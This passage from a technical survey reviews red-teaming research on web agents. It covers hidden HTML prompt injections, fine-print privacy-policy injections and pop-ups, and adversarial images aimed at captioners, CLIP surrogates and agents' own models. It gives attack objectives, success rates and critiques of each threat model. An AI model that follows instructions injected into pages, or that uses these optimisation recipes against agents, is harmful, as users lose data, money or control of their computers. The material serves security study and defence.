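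summed over pairs and averaged over pages. Here $\pi_\theta(q \mid h)$ is the probability that the prompter writes $q$ for that page, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability after the second step. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ controls how far the prompter may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the prompter favours the successful text over the failed one more strongly than it did before. None of this requires gradients through the target agent, only a record of what it did.

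The researchers used 240 Mind2Web tasks for training and 200 for testing, from finance, medicine, housing and cooking. They tried ten candidate texts per training task on the agent, or about 2,400 trials. An attack succeeded if the agent chose the expected field and operation and typed the attacker's value exactly. Attacks on SeeAct succeeded in 97.5% of test cases with GPT-4V and 99.8% with Gemini 1.5. Without the DPO step, the rate for GPT-4V was 69.5%. The prompter seems to have learned from failed attempts how very small differences in wording affect the result, since changing one pronoun was enough to turn a failed text into a successful one.

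Once an AdvAgent text worked, the attacker could change its target, for example from NVIDIA to another company, and it still worked 98.5% of the time on GPT-4V. Moving successful texts from the aria-label to another hidden attribute also made little difference, with an ASR of 97.0%. Moving them from after the expected field to before it lowered the average ASR to 71.0%, and the ASR on finance sites to 26.0%. AdvAgent's texts had probably adapted to the position used in training. EIA worked best above the genuine field, so neither position is always better.

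Query access to the target model mattered more than position. When Xu and colleagues tested texts that had succeeded on GPT-4V against Gemini 1.5, only 18.0% worked, mostly on medical sites. Three defences that changed the agent's prompt reduced success much less than switching models did, leaving the attack success rate against Gemini 1.5 at 88.8% or higher. Both models predate 2025, so these rates are also out of date.

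The attack also relies on some knowledge of the task, because the researchers place the trigger at the field the agent should use next. An attacker on a trading site can guess that agents will use the box for a share's name, even if the attacker doesn't know which share they want. The right field would be harder to predict on a site with many possible tasks.

Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, object that AdvAgent tested its attack on frozen HTML snapshots and never in a working web environment. The objection is sound and applies equally to EIA. On a frozen page, the agent starts at the right step and nothing happens after it types. On a live site, it might never reach that step, or it might see NVIDIA on the confirmation page and correct the order. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and explain that agents at the time completed too few tasks to test whole runs.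 Their 97.5% is therefore the share of single steps on which the agent typed the wrong value, and is weak evidence of how many wrong purchases would follow.

A dishonest developer at a trading site might not need AdvAgent, because they could use a script to change the order after the agent had entered it correctly. The attack would be more useful to someone with less power than the paper assumes, such as an intruder who can edit an HTML attribute but not run a script. Xu and colleagues did not test this scenario, but their method requires little more than control of that one attribute.

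### Site operators in two studies from 2025

Chen and colleagues tested how agents behave when the site itself is deceptive. They took 39 Mind2Web tasks on 19 real websites, mostly in areas with sensitive data such as travel, health and government, and made six altered versions of each page, for a total of 234 test pages. The agents' instructions described them as privacy-conscious. The instructions also included invented personal details, such as a credit score and a health insurance number, so an attack could obtain data that the task didn't require.

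In the study's new attack, fine-print injection, a privacy policy appears before the user's task is complete. The policy contains commands to the agent and a plausible reason for collecting unrelated data. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the command, for example by opening a phishing page and entering sensitive information there. Two of the other attacks used only ordinary page features. One added a form field for data the task did not require, and succeeded if the agent filled it in. The other switched on a paid subscription by default, and succeeded if the agent left it on.

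| Agent | Fine-print injection | Unnecessary field | Subscription left on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 17.9% | 7.7% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 23.1% | 97.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.4% | 76.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.0% | 25.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.0% | 17.9% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.8% | 25.6% | 100% |

Each figure covers 39 tasks. Operator looks the safest partly because it often failed to finish. It completed only 49% of the tasks with fine print, while the other agents completed 74–97%. The remaining attacks were weaker. Links to phishing pages succeeded in 0–38% of tasks, links that froze the page in 0–18%, and emotional appeals to buy a subscription in less than 3%.

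Chen and colleagues also gave the pages to 39 people, each of whom did six tasks. All but one accepted the malicious privacy policy, and the attack succeeded against 90% of them, meaning they went on to enter inappropriate data. So a person watching the agent might not have stopped it. The comparison for subscriptions is less clear, because the human rate is 77% in the paper's table but 36% in its text.

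A deceptive site could always trick human visitors into keeping a subscription, though agents fell for it more reliably. With an agent, the site could also obtain a credit score that the user had supplied for another purpose, which fits the earlier point about reaching beyond the page. Chen and colleagues include people who post reviews among their possible attackers, but a reviewer cannot normally add a form field or a privacy policy to someone else's site, so the results mostly describe what owners and intruders can do.

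*SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on working copies of six kinds of site, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. In the environment attacks, the attacker controls the page's structure, styling and content, but not the browser's own controls or the agent's system prompt. Nine models each attempted all 330 tasks, for a total of 2,970 runs. Only 120 of the tasks involve a hostile page, and the other 210 involve a hostile user.

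The agents received Set-of-Marks screenshots with a text list of the marked elements. An attack counted as successful if the site's records showed at the end of the run that the attacker had achieved the final goal. This is a more demanding test than a single step on a frozen page, although each rate is based on only 30 tasks per model.

Pop-ups succeeded in 77–100% of runs, depending on the model, including 97% for GPT-5 and 93% for Claude Sonnet 4. Instructions hidden in the page's text succeeded much less often, in 37% of runs for GPT-5, 23% for Claude Sonnet 4 and at most 47% for any model. Distracting visual elements succeeded in 23–50% of runs. Success rates for deceptive advertisements ranged from 3% for two models trained specifically on GUIs to 93% for Seed-1.5-VL, a model designed for agent work. Training on GUIs did not protect against every attack, as pop-ups still succeeded against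 the same two models in 80% and 77% of runs.

Ying and colleagues also ran a small test on the live Amazon and Wikipedia sites and concluded that the benchmark's threats carry over to real websites. They did not control the live content, so they tested only malicious user requests. The test therefore provides no evidence about attacks by a site's operator.

### Agents that see only screenshots

Hidden HTML cannot influence an agent that never receives it. *SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, studies agents that work entirely from screenshots, and *Mind the Web* (2025) lists OpenAI's Operator among the agents that perceive pages in this way. For such an agent, the observation $s_t$ is the rendered image $I(h)$. AdvAgent requires its changes to leave that image exactly as it was:

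$$I(h_{\mathrm{adv}}) = I(h)$$

An agent that uses only screenshots receives the same input with or without an invisible trigger, so the trigger cannot change its decision. The invisible versions of the attacks by Liao and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues therefore cannot work on such agents, although both papers describe their methods as readily applicable to agents that use screenshots, HTML or both. EIA's results are consistent with this, since the full request did not leak until the trigger became faintly visible to the stage that read only the screenshot.

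The site's operator can still show the agent a pop-up or a false privacy policy, though a person watching might also see it. An attacker who also has the model's weights can alter the page's pixels too subtly for people to notice, as in *WebInject* (2025). The operator can also change what a click does. WebInject keeps the page usable by laying the original buttons, made transparent, over the altered image, so clicks land on invisible elements. A hostile operator could put a different button there. The agent would then choose correctly from what it saw but trigger a different action, as would a human visitor.

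It is harder to judge from these studies how well screenshot agents resist operators in practice. Chen and colleagues describe all six of their agents as screenshot-based, but Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 accept only text, so at least those two must have received the page in another form.

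## What does access to a captioning model's parameters add?

An agent built on a text-only model needs a captioner to describe images such as product photos. Some agents whose main model can process images also use a captioner, because the descriptions help them complete tasks. The captioner is often a small open model whose weights anyone can download. With those weights, an attacker can alter a photo to control its caption. Wu and colleagues tested this attack alongside two others that don't need the captioner's weights.

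### A seller with one listing

The attacker in the study is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller or forum poster. With text access, they can add one piece of text to their own listing. With image access, they can alter one image, changing each pixel value by at most 16/256, or about 6% of its range. Wu and colleagues call for more research on image access because an altered photo is harder to detect than a planted instruction, and its owner can plausibly deny having altered it.

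Their benchmark, VWA-Adv, has 200 adversarial tasks. To build each one, the researchers took an ordinary VisualWebArena task that an agent had completed, picked a random image or text from the agent's route as the trigger, and wrote a goal for the attacker. In some tasks the goal is "illusioning", or giving the agent a false belief about an item, such as its colour, price or seller's email address. In others it is "goal misdirection", or getting the agent to do something the user didn't ask for, such as adding the attacker's item to the basket or upvoting a post. Every run starts on the page that contains the trigger, so the success rates below assume the agent is exposed to it.

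### How the captioner attack works

A captioner writes a description one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the image and the words so far. For an original photo $x$ and a target text $z$, the attacker looks for a small change to the pixels, $\delta$, that makes the captioner as likely as possible to write $z$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/256} \; \log p(z \mid x+\delta) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/256} \; \sum_j \log p(z_j \mid z_{<j},\, x+\delta)$$

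With the captioner's weights, the attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel value would affect this probability. A gradient-based attack adjusts these values in the direction that helps the attacker, trims any change that exceeds the bound, and repeats. The computation fits on one A6000 or A100 graphics card, which anyone can rent.

The target text doesn't have to resemble a caption. The first version of Wu and colleagues' paper, posted in June 2024, lists 12 target texts, several of them long instructions addressed to the agent. The captioner reproduced 11 of them exactly. An attacker who has the captioner's weights and controls an image can therefore do almost as much as one who controls text. Without the weights, a seller who controls only a photo can influence what the agent sees but can't easily feed it chosen text.

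### Attacking without the captioner's weights

For attacks through text access, Wu and colleagues placed an instruction in the attacker's listing. They chose wording that worked well against GPT-4V, so the attacker needs query access to that model or a similar one, but not access to model parameters.

For image access, they used surrogate models from the CLIP family. CLIP models represent images and phrases in a shared space, so that a photo of a blue kettle ends up close to the words "a blue kettle". Many vision-language models process images with an encoder of this kind, so an image that misleads CLIP may mislead them too. Suppose the attacker has a photo of a grey kettle and wants agents to see a blue one. The target phrase $y^+$ is "a blue kettle", and the negative phrase $y^-$ is "a grey kettle". The attack moves the photo toward the first phrase and away from the second, for four CLIP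 encoders at once:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/256} \; \sum_{i=1}^{4} \Big[ \cos\big(E_i(x+\delta),\, T_i(y^+)\big) - \cos\big(E_i(x+\delta),\, T_i(y^-)\big) \Big]$$

Here $E_i$ and $T_i$ are the image and text encoders of the $i$-th CLIP model, and the cosine measures how closely their outputs point in the same direction.

The negative phrase and the use of several encoders each made the attack much more successful. When the attack targeted visible features such as an object's type or colour, GPT-4V described 71% of the altered images as the attacker wanted. The rate fell to 46% without the negative phrase, and to between 9% and 31% with a single encoder. Optimising the image at a low resolution (180 pixels) also helped. Wu and colleagues think that a larger image makes it easier for the optimiser to find patterns that fool only the surrogates.

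In those tests, GPT-4V described each image separately. The attack was weaker when the image was part of a screenshot. In a simulation, the researchers placed an altered image and three normal ones on a blank background and asked the model to pick the one that matched the attacker's description. A 256-pixel image in a 512-pixel screenshot succeeded 55% of the time. A 128-pixel image in a 2,048-pixel screenshot succeeded 29% of the time, or 13% when the model also received text about the original image. The researchers attribute the difference to the image's relative size, but its absolute size seems to matter as well. When text was present, a 256-pixel image in the 2,048-pixel screenshot succeeded more often than a 128-pixel image in the 512-pixel one (33% against 22%), even though it took up a smaller share of the screen.

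### Results on GPT-4o

The main results are for agents running GPT-4o. An attack counted as successful if a script found that the attacker's goal had been met. A caption counted as adversarial if an agent that followed it perfectly would achieve that goal.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Source of the captions | Adversarial captions | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text injection | One text in the listing; no parameters | Not part of the attack | Not applicable | 40% |
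| Captioner attack | One image; the captioner's weights | External captioner | 92% | 31% |
| CLIP attack | One image; surrogate models | GPT-4o itself | 38% | 19% |
| CLIP attack | One image; surrogate models | No captions | Not applicable | 10% |

For an attacker limited to one image, the captioner's weights raised the ASR to 31%, compared with 10% or 19% for the CLIP attack. The comparison is imperfect because the agents also got their captions from different sources. Text injection reached 40% without any weights. For a seller who can already inject text through a product description, the weights add disguise, since a shopper or moderator could notice a strange instruction in the description but probably not a faint pattern in the photo. The weights matter more to an attacker who can upload a picture but cannot write freely.

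The paper's headline figure of 67% comes from the captioner attack, in which the attacker has the captioner's weights, on an agent running GPT-4V, the older of the two OpenAI models. The first version of the paper gives separate rates for the two kinds of goal, as well as the share of tasks each agent completed without an attack.

| Main model | Illusioning ASR | Goal misdirection ASR | Tasks completed with captioner | Tasks completed without captions |
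|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 75% | 57% | 82% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 28% | 62% | 44% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 45% | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 11% | 74% | 73% |

GPT-4o was much harder to misdirect than the others. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be due to OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, a training method that teaches a model to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. Such training would do less to prevent illusioning, because a caption with a false price contains no instruction.

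All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates are historical. In a re-test on open-weight models, Han and colleagues counted only clicks that the browser carried out and found rates of 8.9–15.6% for versions of the attack.

### Is the study only about white-box attackers?

AdInject's criticism that this work relies on model parameters applies only to the captioner attack. Text injection and the CLIP attack use no parameters from the target agent, and text injection was the most successful of the attacks on GPT-4o.

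The captioner attack is tailored to a captioner rather than to the main model, which chooses the actions, so the objection by Wang and colleagues that each trigger suits only one agent also needs qualifying. The attack worked to varying degrees with main models from three companies, though the attacker had no access to their weights. An attacker would still need to know or guess which captioner an agent uses.

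The attacks also often worked with other user requests. When an attack had succeeded, the researchers kept the same starting page and gave the agent a different request. The captioner attack succeeded again in 67–87% of cases, depending on the main model, and the CLIP attack in 56–70%. These rates are higher than the original success rates because they include only images that had already worked once.

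AdInject's attacker is still weaker in that they cannot interact with any agent. Wu and colleagues chose their injected text by its effect on GPT-4V and used GPT-4V to compare settings for the CLIP attack. Both attacks are black-box, but developing them involved querying a commercial model.

### Why the agent trusts the caption

The captioner attack barely affects how the main model perceives the image. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4V to caption the altered images, it described them accurately 95% of the time and never produced the attacker's text. When GPT-4V was part of an agent and received the same images with the false captions, it usually acted on the captions. The researchers conclude that these models rely heavily on text when it conflicts with the image.

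The obvious remedy is to have the main model write its own captions, which removes most of the effect of an image optimised for the external captioner. In the first version of the paper, the captioner attack achieved illusioning goals in only 5–6% of cases against agents that captioned their own images, so the attack depends heavily on knowing which captioner the agent uses. After the switch to self-captioning, GPT-4V's task completion fell from 82% to 77%, and the other three models did about as well as before.

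But agents were more vulnerable to the CLIP attack when they captioned images themselves. GPT-4V's illusioning rate was 43% with its own captions and 21% without captions. For GPT-4o, the rates were 34% and 18%. One likely reason is that the model captions each image separately, without the surrounding page that made the attack harder in the simulation. Captioning with a large commercial model is also expensive, because about 70% of the web pages in the evaluation had more than ten images.

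Wu and colleagues also tested consistency checks between components, as well as prompts that told the agent to ignore instructions in the page and to trust the image over its description when the two conflicted. They report only limited gains. Consistency checks are reasonable in principle because several separate components are harder to fool than one, but they add cost and delay. The 95% figure suggests that GPT-4V could have spotted many of the false captions if something had made it compare them with the images.

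### Agent graphs and edge weights

A single success rate doesn't show which part of an agent failed. Wu and colleagues therefore represent an agent as a graph. Each node is a component, such as the captioner or the main model, and each edge carries the output of one component to the next. For an output $c$ on an edge, they define its adversarial influence, $\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)$, as the highest success rate the attacker could expect if that output is passed on and nothing further along is attacked. The weight of an edge $e$ is the average over the outputs it carries:

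$$\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_e}\big[\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)\big]$$

where $p_e$ is the distribution of those outputs once the attacker has done their work.

In the paper's example, 80% of captions contain instructions to pursue the attacker's goal, and the main model follows these half the time. The edge from the captioner to the main model has a weight of 0.8, because a model that always followed the captions would achieve the attacker's goal in 80% of runs. The edge that carries the main model's actions has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The drop from 0.8 to 0.4 measures how much the main model protects the agent.

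With GPT-4o, the attacker's image likewise started with a weight of 1. The external captioner lowered it only to 0.92, and GPT-4o then lowered it to 0.31, stopping about two thirds of what the captioner let through. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, the CLIP attack's weight fell to 0.38 at the captioning stage and to 0.19 after the model chose its actions. The captioning stage was much more robust in this case, but the attack was also different.

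The method lets researchers measure the weight of a captioner's edge once and reuse it with any main model. However, the weight is a worst case, so a developer who saw only the 0.92 would overestimate the danger to an agent running GPT-4o by a factor of three.

### Evaluators and value functions

Developers sometimes add components that check an agent's work. In a reflexion agent, an evaluator reviews the whole attempt and decides whether it met the user's goal. If not, the evaluator writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the agent tries again. In a tree search agent, the main model proposes several actions, and a value function helps choose between them by estimating how promising each one is.

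Wu and colleagues measured the captioner attack's success rate (ASR) on an agent with each of the two components, first attacking only the captioner and then attacking the component as well. The ASR was 31% on the agent with neither component.

| Added component | ASR if the component is not attacked | ASR if the component is also attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 25% | 36% |
| Value function | 26% | 38% |

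A sound evaluator can reject an attempt that served the attacker and send the agent back to the user's task, but a compromised one can accept that attempt, or reject a correct one and write a reflection that points the agent toward the attacker's goal. The paper's abstract reports relative increases of 15% and 20% over the basic agent, while the rounded rates imply about 16% and 23%. The absolute differences are modest. If each rate covers all 200 tasks, the rise from 31% to 36% is ten tasks.

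The lower rates apply only if the attacker's content doesn't compromise the component. That is hard to ensure for an evaluator that reviews the whole attempt, because the attempt includes the attacker's listing. A developer who adds an evaluator as a safeguard should therefore test it with hostile content in its input. Testing the agent with an uncompromised evaluator would make the evaluator look protective when it might make the agent easier to attack.

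### Do agents still use captioners?

The main argument that the attack is realistic is that captioners are easy to obtain. Wu and colleagues point out that the components that process an agent's input often run on the client rather than on the main model provider's server. Developers tend to choose small open models for these components, and an attacker can download the same ones. Access to a captioner's weights is therefore a much weaker assumption than access to GPT-4o's.

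An agent can work without a captioner, and an attack on the captioner then has no target. The benefit of captioning was already shrinking in 2024. A captioner raised GPT-4V's task completion by 22 percentage points but GPT-4o's by only one point, so a developer using GPT-4o had little reason to add a captioner.

Some agents use an external captioner and others don't, but no published survey seems to have counted how many use one in 2026. Han and colleagues give their own VisualWebArena agents captions from BLIP-2, an open captioning model, but note that SeeAct and WebVoyager, two widely studied web agents, don't use a captioner. The agent in *WARC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for short tasks on web pages, observes pages only through screenshots.

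*WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) presents a web agent that uses a separate open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to caption images for its main model, GLM-4-32B. The agent completed 48.7% of VisualWebArena tasks, compared with 52.9% for WALT, an agent running GPT-5, so this design remains competitive. WebChallenger's developers chose open models partly because proprietary ones are too expensive for repetitive work. The captioner attack is therefore most relevant to agents built from cheap open models, where the attacker may also have the weights of the main model.

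Nobody appears to have tried the captioner attack on Hwang and colleagues' WebChallenger, where the attacker's text would have to pass through more stages than in the agents from 2024. WebChallenger first selects the sections of the page that seem relevant. It then extracts details from them, including descriptions of images above a minimum size, and condenses the details into a one-paragraph summary before choosing an action. An instruction hidden in a caption could disappear at any of these stages. A false colour or price might survive more easily, because it looks like the kind of detail the agent is trying to extract. The agent also saves extracted details and reuses them while a section remains unchanged, so a false description could affect later steps.

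Captioners are also used outside web browsing. *SeeingEye* (2025) pairs a small vision model with a text-only reasoning model, which depends on the vision model's descriptions. *Read Before You Use* (2026) tests captions as memory, either in place of stored images or alongside them. If a web agent stored captions this way, an attacker's text might remain in its memory after the agent left the page, though the study didn't test attacks.

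An agent that works only from screenshots has no captioner to attack, so an attacker needs the weights of its main model to compute gradients through the agent.

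## What can an attacker do with the weights of the agent's own model?

With the weights of the model that chooses an agent's actions, an attacker can optimise the action directly instead of relying on a misleading caption. The attacker picks a target action $a^*$, such as a click on their own listing, and looks for a small change to some pixels that makes the model likely to output it:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(a^* \mid p_u,\, s(\delta),\, H)\big]$$

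Here $\delta$ is the change to the pixels, $s(\delta)$ is the screenshot that contains it, $p_u$ is the user's request, and $H$ is the list of earlier actions. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the situations the attacker prepares for. Four attacks from 2025 and 2026 use this method. The attacker controls the whole page in the first, one region of the screen in the second, and a single image in the other two. The average has to cover more situations when the attacker controls less.

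### WebInject and the monitor problem

The final version of *WebInject*, an attack first known as EnvInjection, appeared at a conference in November 2025. The attacker owns a page or has broken into it, and can change every pixel the browser draws, but cannot edit the agent's screenshot directly. Gradients can't pass through the monitor's colour conversion or the agent's resizing step, so the attacker can't calculate how a change to the page would affect the model's output.

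In *WebInject*, the researchers replaced both steps with approximations while they optimised the trigger. For each monitor, they trained a neural network to imitate the colour conversion, using 16,240 pairs of images from before and after it. They also swapped the agent's resizing for a version that lets gradients through. An attacker could do the same without owning the monitors, because the colour profiles of many models are public. Monitors also differ in size, so the attack changes only the part of the page that fits on all of the targeted monitors. The attacker then solves

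$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{p,\,d,\,H} -\log P\big(a^* \mid p,\; r'(N_d(I_d+\delta)),\; H\big)$$

where $I_d$ is the page as the browser draws it for monitor $d$, $N_d$ is the network that imitates the colour conversion, and $r'$ is the substitute for resizing. The sum covers a set of likely requests $p$, the targeted monitors, and random action histories $H$, since the attacker cannot see the agent's real history. Once the attacker has found $\delta$, a script in the page adds it to the pixels on display.

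The researchers tested five open models from 2024 and 2025: UI-TARS, Phi-4, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. The test pages were saved copies of real pages and pages written by GPT-4 Turbo. The target was usually a click at a random point on the screen, and an attack succeeded only if the model's output matched that click exactly. With a bound of 16/255, the attack success rate (ASR) was 96.3–97.5%, depending on the model. The highest ASR for pop-ups with written instructions was 34.5%.

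The researchers also optimised perturbations on the screenshot, as earlier attacks had done, and then added them to the page. These attacks had a success rate of zero against all five models, which the researchers attribute to the colour conversion. The main tests used a single monitor, but the attack success rate fell only slightly when the attack had to work on several.

Rewording the user's request lowered the ASR only slightly, from 98.8% to 95.7% on synthetic blog pages with Gemma 3. However, the researchers describe each perturbation in the evaluation as specific to one page, one request and one action. Visitors to a real page make different requests, so the results don't show how well a single altered page would control all of their agents.

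The researchers acknowledge that an attacker may be unable to change the source code of a highly trusted site such as Amazon. Their threat model better fits a dishonest site owner or an intruder on a poorly protected site. An attacker who controls the page can also keep its layout fixed, so that a click at given coordinates always lands on the same thing. An attacker who can only contribute an image to someone else's page cannot control the layout.

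### Malicious image patches

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker to one region of the screen, called a malicious image patch. The patch covers about a seventh of the screenshot and is either part of a desktop wallpaper or an image in a post on the social network Bluesky. This is still generous to the attacker, since a seller's photo on a shopping site may cover only about 5%.

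The target agent runs in Windows Agent Arena, a test environment for agents that operate a Windows computer. A screen parser finds the buttons, text and icons, and draws Set-of-Marks labels over them. The agent's model, Llama 3.2 Vision from 2024, then replies with Python code that the agent's software runs. The attacker tries to make the model write a complete malicious program, word for word. One test program fills the computer's memory (33 tokens), and the other opens a pornographic website (52 tokens).

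The parser also makes the attack harder, because the attacker can alter the image but not the labels that the parser draws on top of it. The researchers chose regions that no label overlapped. During optimisation, they also checked that the altered pixels had not led the parser to place new labels there.

The first patches were optimised for one request and one screenshot, and later ones were made for every combination of 12 requests and 12 screenshots. The table shows the share of outputs that matched the malicious program exactly. Each range covers two programs and, except in the last row, both the desktop and the social media setting. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one.

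| What the patch was optimised for | Test conditions | ASR at temperature 0 | ASR at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, one screenshot | The same request and screenshot | 100% | 100% |
| One request, one screenshot | New requests, same screenshot | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One request, one screenshot | Same request, new screenshots | 0% | 0% |
| 144 combinations | The same combinations | 100% | 90–93% |
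| 144 combinations | New requests and new screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
| 144 combinations | New requests and screenshots, different parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| 144 combinations | New screenshots, reached after several steps | 42–67% | 38–45% |

A patch optimised for one screenshot often still worked when the request changed, but never when the screen changed. Optimising for many screens fixed this, but took 20,000–28,000 steps instead of 600–3,000.

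The last row is closer to ordinary use. The agent started from an empty desktop with a request to summarise the latest posts on Bluesky, and needed up to ten steps to reach the site. The researchers then placed the patch in the screenshot. By that point, the model's input also contained a record of its earlier actions, and the patch worked less often than at the first step.

The "new screenshots" varied in limited ways. On the desktop, the icons moved but never covered the patch. On Bluesky, the surrounding posts changed, but the post with the patch always appeared first. The results therefore show that a patch can still work when the content around it changes, but they provide little evidence about whether it would work elsewhere on the screen.

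Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has to encounter the patch and run a model the attacker prepared for, but they argue that a large number of users could make up for low odds. If these agents had hundreds of millions of users, as chatbots do, an attack that succeeded against one user in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. However, the study doesn't estimate the success rate in ordinary use, because every test placed the patch on the agent's screen.

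### Chameleon

On a shopping site, a seller's photo can appear anywhere in the results, next to products the seller has never seen. Zhang and colleagues designed the Chameleon attack to work under these conditions with a single uploaded image.

They solve this by training the image on many simulated pages. GPT-4o makes one template per site by stripping the real products or posts from the HTML, so the template still looks like the original. The researchers also collected an average of more than 5,000 items per site, such as product photos with their titles and prices. At each training step, software fills the template with a random selection of these items, adds the attacker's image, and draws the page. Another model writes a request that a user might make there.

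The researchers noticed that attacks tended to fail when the model's attention was spread across the page. Attention weights measure how strongly a model draws on each part of its input as it produces a token. The attack therefore minimises a joint loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}}(a, \hat a) + \lambda\, \frac{\bar A_{\mathrm{out}}}{\bar A_{\mathrm{in}}}$$

The first term, the cross-entropy between the model's output $a$ and the target action $\hat a$, falls as the target becomes more likely. In the attention term, $\bar A_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the model's average attention to the attacker's image and $\bar A_{\mathrm{out}}$ its average attention to the rest of the screenshot. The attack can lower this ratio by drawing attention to the image. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.3.

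The target action was a command to open a malicious web address. The researchers tested the attack on 1,200 simulated pages for each of six sites, using images and requests that had not appeared in training. They compared it with two simpler methods: standard gradient optimisation, which alters the image without any page around it, and their version of the image patch attack, which uses 12 handmade screenshots per image. Each table cell gives the ASR in per cent for standard gradient optimisation, image patches and Chameleon, in that order. Only outputs that matched the target command exactly count as successes.

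| Site | UI-TARS-7B-DPO | OS-Atlas-Base-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3.17 / 5.67 / 20.75 | 4.25 / 6.17 / 23.67 | 2.50 / 6.75 / 9.42 | 4.75 / 9.17 / 37.17 |
| Taobao | 2.83 / 4.42 / 22.58 | 5.17 / 7.25 / 33.17 | 4.00 / 8.17 / 14.42 | 6.25 / 10.17 / 43.00 |
| RedNote | 4.08 / 5.17 / 23.25 | 3.83 / 3.92 / 26.42 | 4.67 / 7.08 / 17.58 | 7.08 / 7.92 / 60.75 |
| Bilibili | 5.75 / 7.17 / 41.58 | 7.08 / 9.92 / 35.50 | 6.83 / 11.50 / 22.42 | 8.17 / 14.67 / 50.83 |
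| NetEase Cloud Music | 6.58 / 11.08 / 41.08 | 8.00 / 10.08 / 43.75 | 7.58 / 14.17 / 25.93 | 8.75 / 15.25 / 76.58 |
| QQ Music | 1.25 / 1.33 / 8.08 | 3.25 / 3.50 / 33.08 | 2.08 / 4.17 / 9.92 | 3.50 / 9.42 / 32.08 |
| Average | 3.94 / 5.81 / 26.22 | 5.26 / 6.81 / 32.60 | 4.61 / 8.64 / 16.62 | 6.42 / 11.10 / 50.07 |

On OS-Atlas-Base-7B, the average attack success rate was 5.26% for standard gradient optimisation, 6.81% for image patches and 32.60% for Chameleon. All four models are small and open, and only UI-TARS is from 2025. UI-TARS and OS-Atlas are versions of Qwen2-VL trained further for GUI tasks, and both were easier to attack than the original.

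The comparison probably exaggerates Chameleon's advantage over image patches. Aichberger and colleagues prepared their patches for 144 combinations of request and screenshot and let them cover a seventh of the screen. The patches in this comparison were trained on only 12 screenshots. Chameleon was also trained on pages from the simulator that produced the test pages.

When the researchers trained Chameleon on 100 screenshots collected by hand instead of simulated pages, its average attack success rate fell from 32.60% to 16.68% on OS-Atlas and from 50.07% to 34.03% on LLaVA. When they instead removed the attention term, which they call the Attention Black Hole, the rate fell to 28.04% on OS-Atlas and 42.62% on LLaVA. The simulated pages therefore contributed more than the attention term.

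Chameleon's figures are conservative in one respect, because exact matching counts an extra space in the model's output as a failure. But no browser carried out the command in the main test. An agent did run freely in one demonstration, on a local copy of NetEase Cloud Music. It was asked to open the first recommended playlist, and it did so when the image was clean but went to the attacker's promotional page when the image was altered.

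### Why success on a fixed screenshot can vanish on a live page

A seller who wants an agent to click their listing usually depends on a numbered label, which, unlike a web address, can lead somewhere different on another page. Suppose the seller optimises a kettle photo on a saved page where the agent's software has given the listing label 21, and the photo makes the model answer "click 21" nearly every time. On the live page, the shop has added two products and changed the order, so the seller's kettle is now number 17 and a rival's listing is number 21. The photo still makes the model answer "click 21", and the browser opens the rival's listing.

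The seller's success rate is therefore a product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{click on listing}) = P(\text{model outputs the label}) \times P(\text{label belongs to the listing})$$

If the first factor is 90% and the listing is equally likely to have any of four labels, the result is 22.5%. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the trigger works equally well in every position. In practice, a new position and new neighbours change the model's input, which can lower the first factor too.

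Agents that answer with screen coordinates have a similar problem, because a layout shift can put a different item at the same point. The page owner in WebInject can prevent this by keeping the layout fixed, but a seller can't.

An attack can also change the model's reasoning and still fail, because the agent's software acts only on the command in the model's answer. If the trigger makes the model recommend the seller's kettle in its reasoning but name a different label in the command, the browser follows the command. An evaluator who reads only the reasoning might count the failed attack as a success.

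### How WebMirage follows the label

Han and colleagues designed WebMirage to address these two problems. The attacker uses both the agent's code and its model's weights to prepare a single image, such as a product thumbnail or profile photo.

WebMirage treats positions that hold the same kind of item at about the same size as interchangeable. The researchers call these positions role slots, and the products in a results grid are a typical example. At each optimisation step, the attack puts the image in a randomly chosen slot and fills the other slots with similar images. It then rebuilds the screenshot and the list of labels, and sets the target to whatever label the attacker's image now has:

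$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{k,z}\Big[-\log P\big(y_k \mid I(x+\delta,\,k,\,z),\; q_k\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $k$ is its slot and $z$ denotes the neighbouring images. The screenshot is $I$, and $q_k$ contains the request, the action history and the list of labelled elements. The main difference from an attack with a fixed target is that the target answer $y_k$ changes with the slot. The pattern therefore has to make the model choose the item whatever its label, and a pattern that simply makes the model output "21" will not do well.

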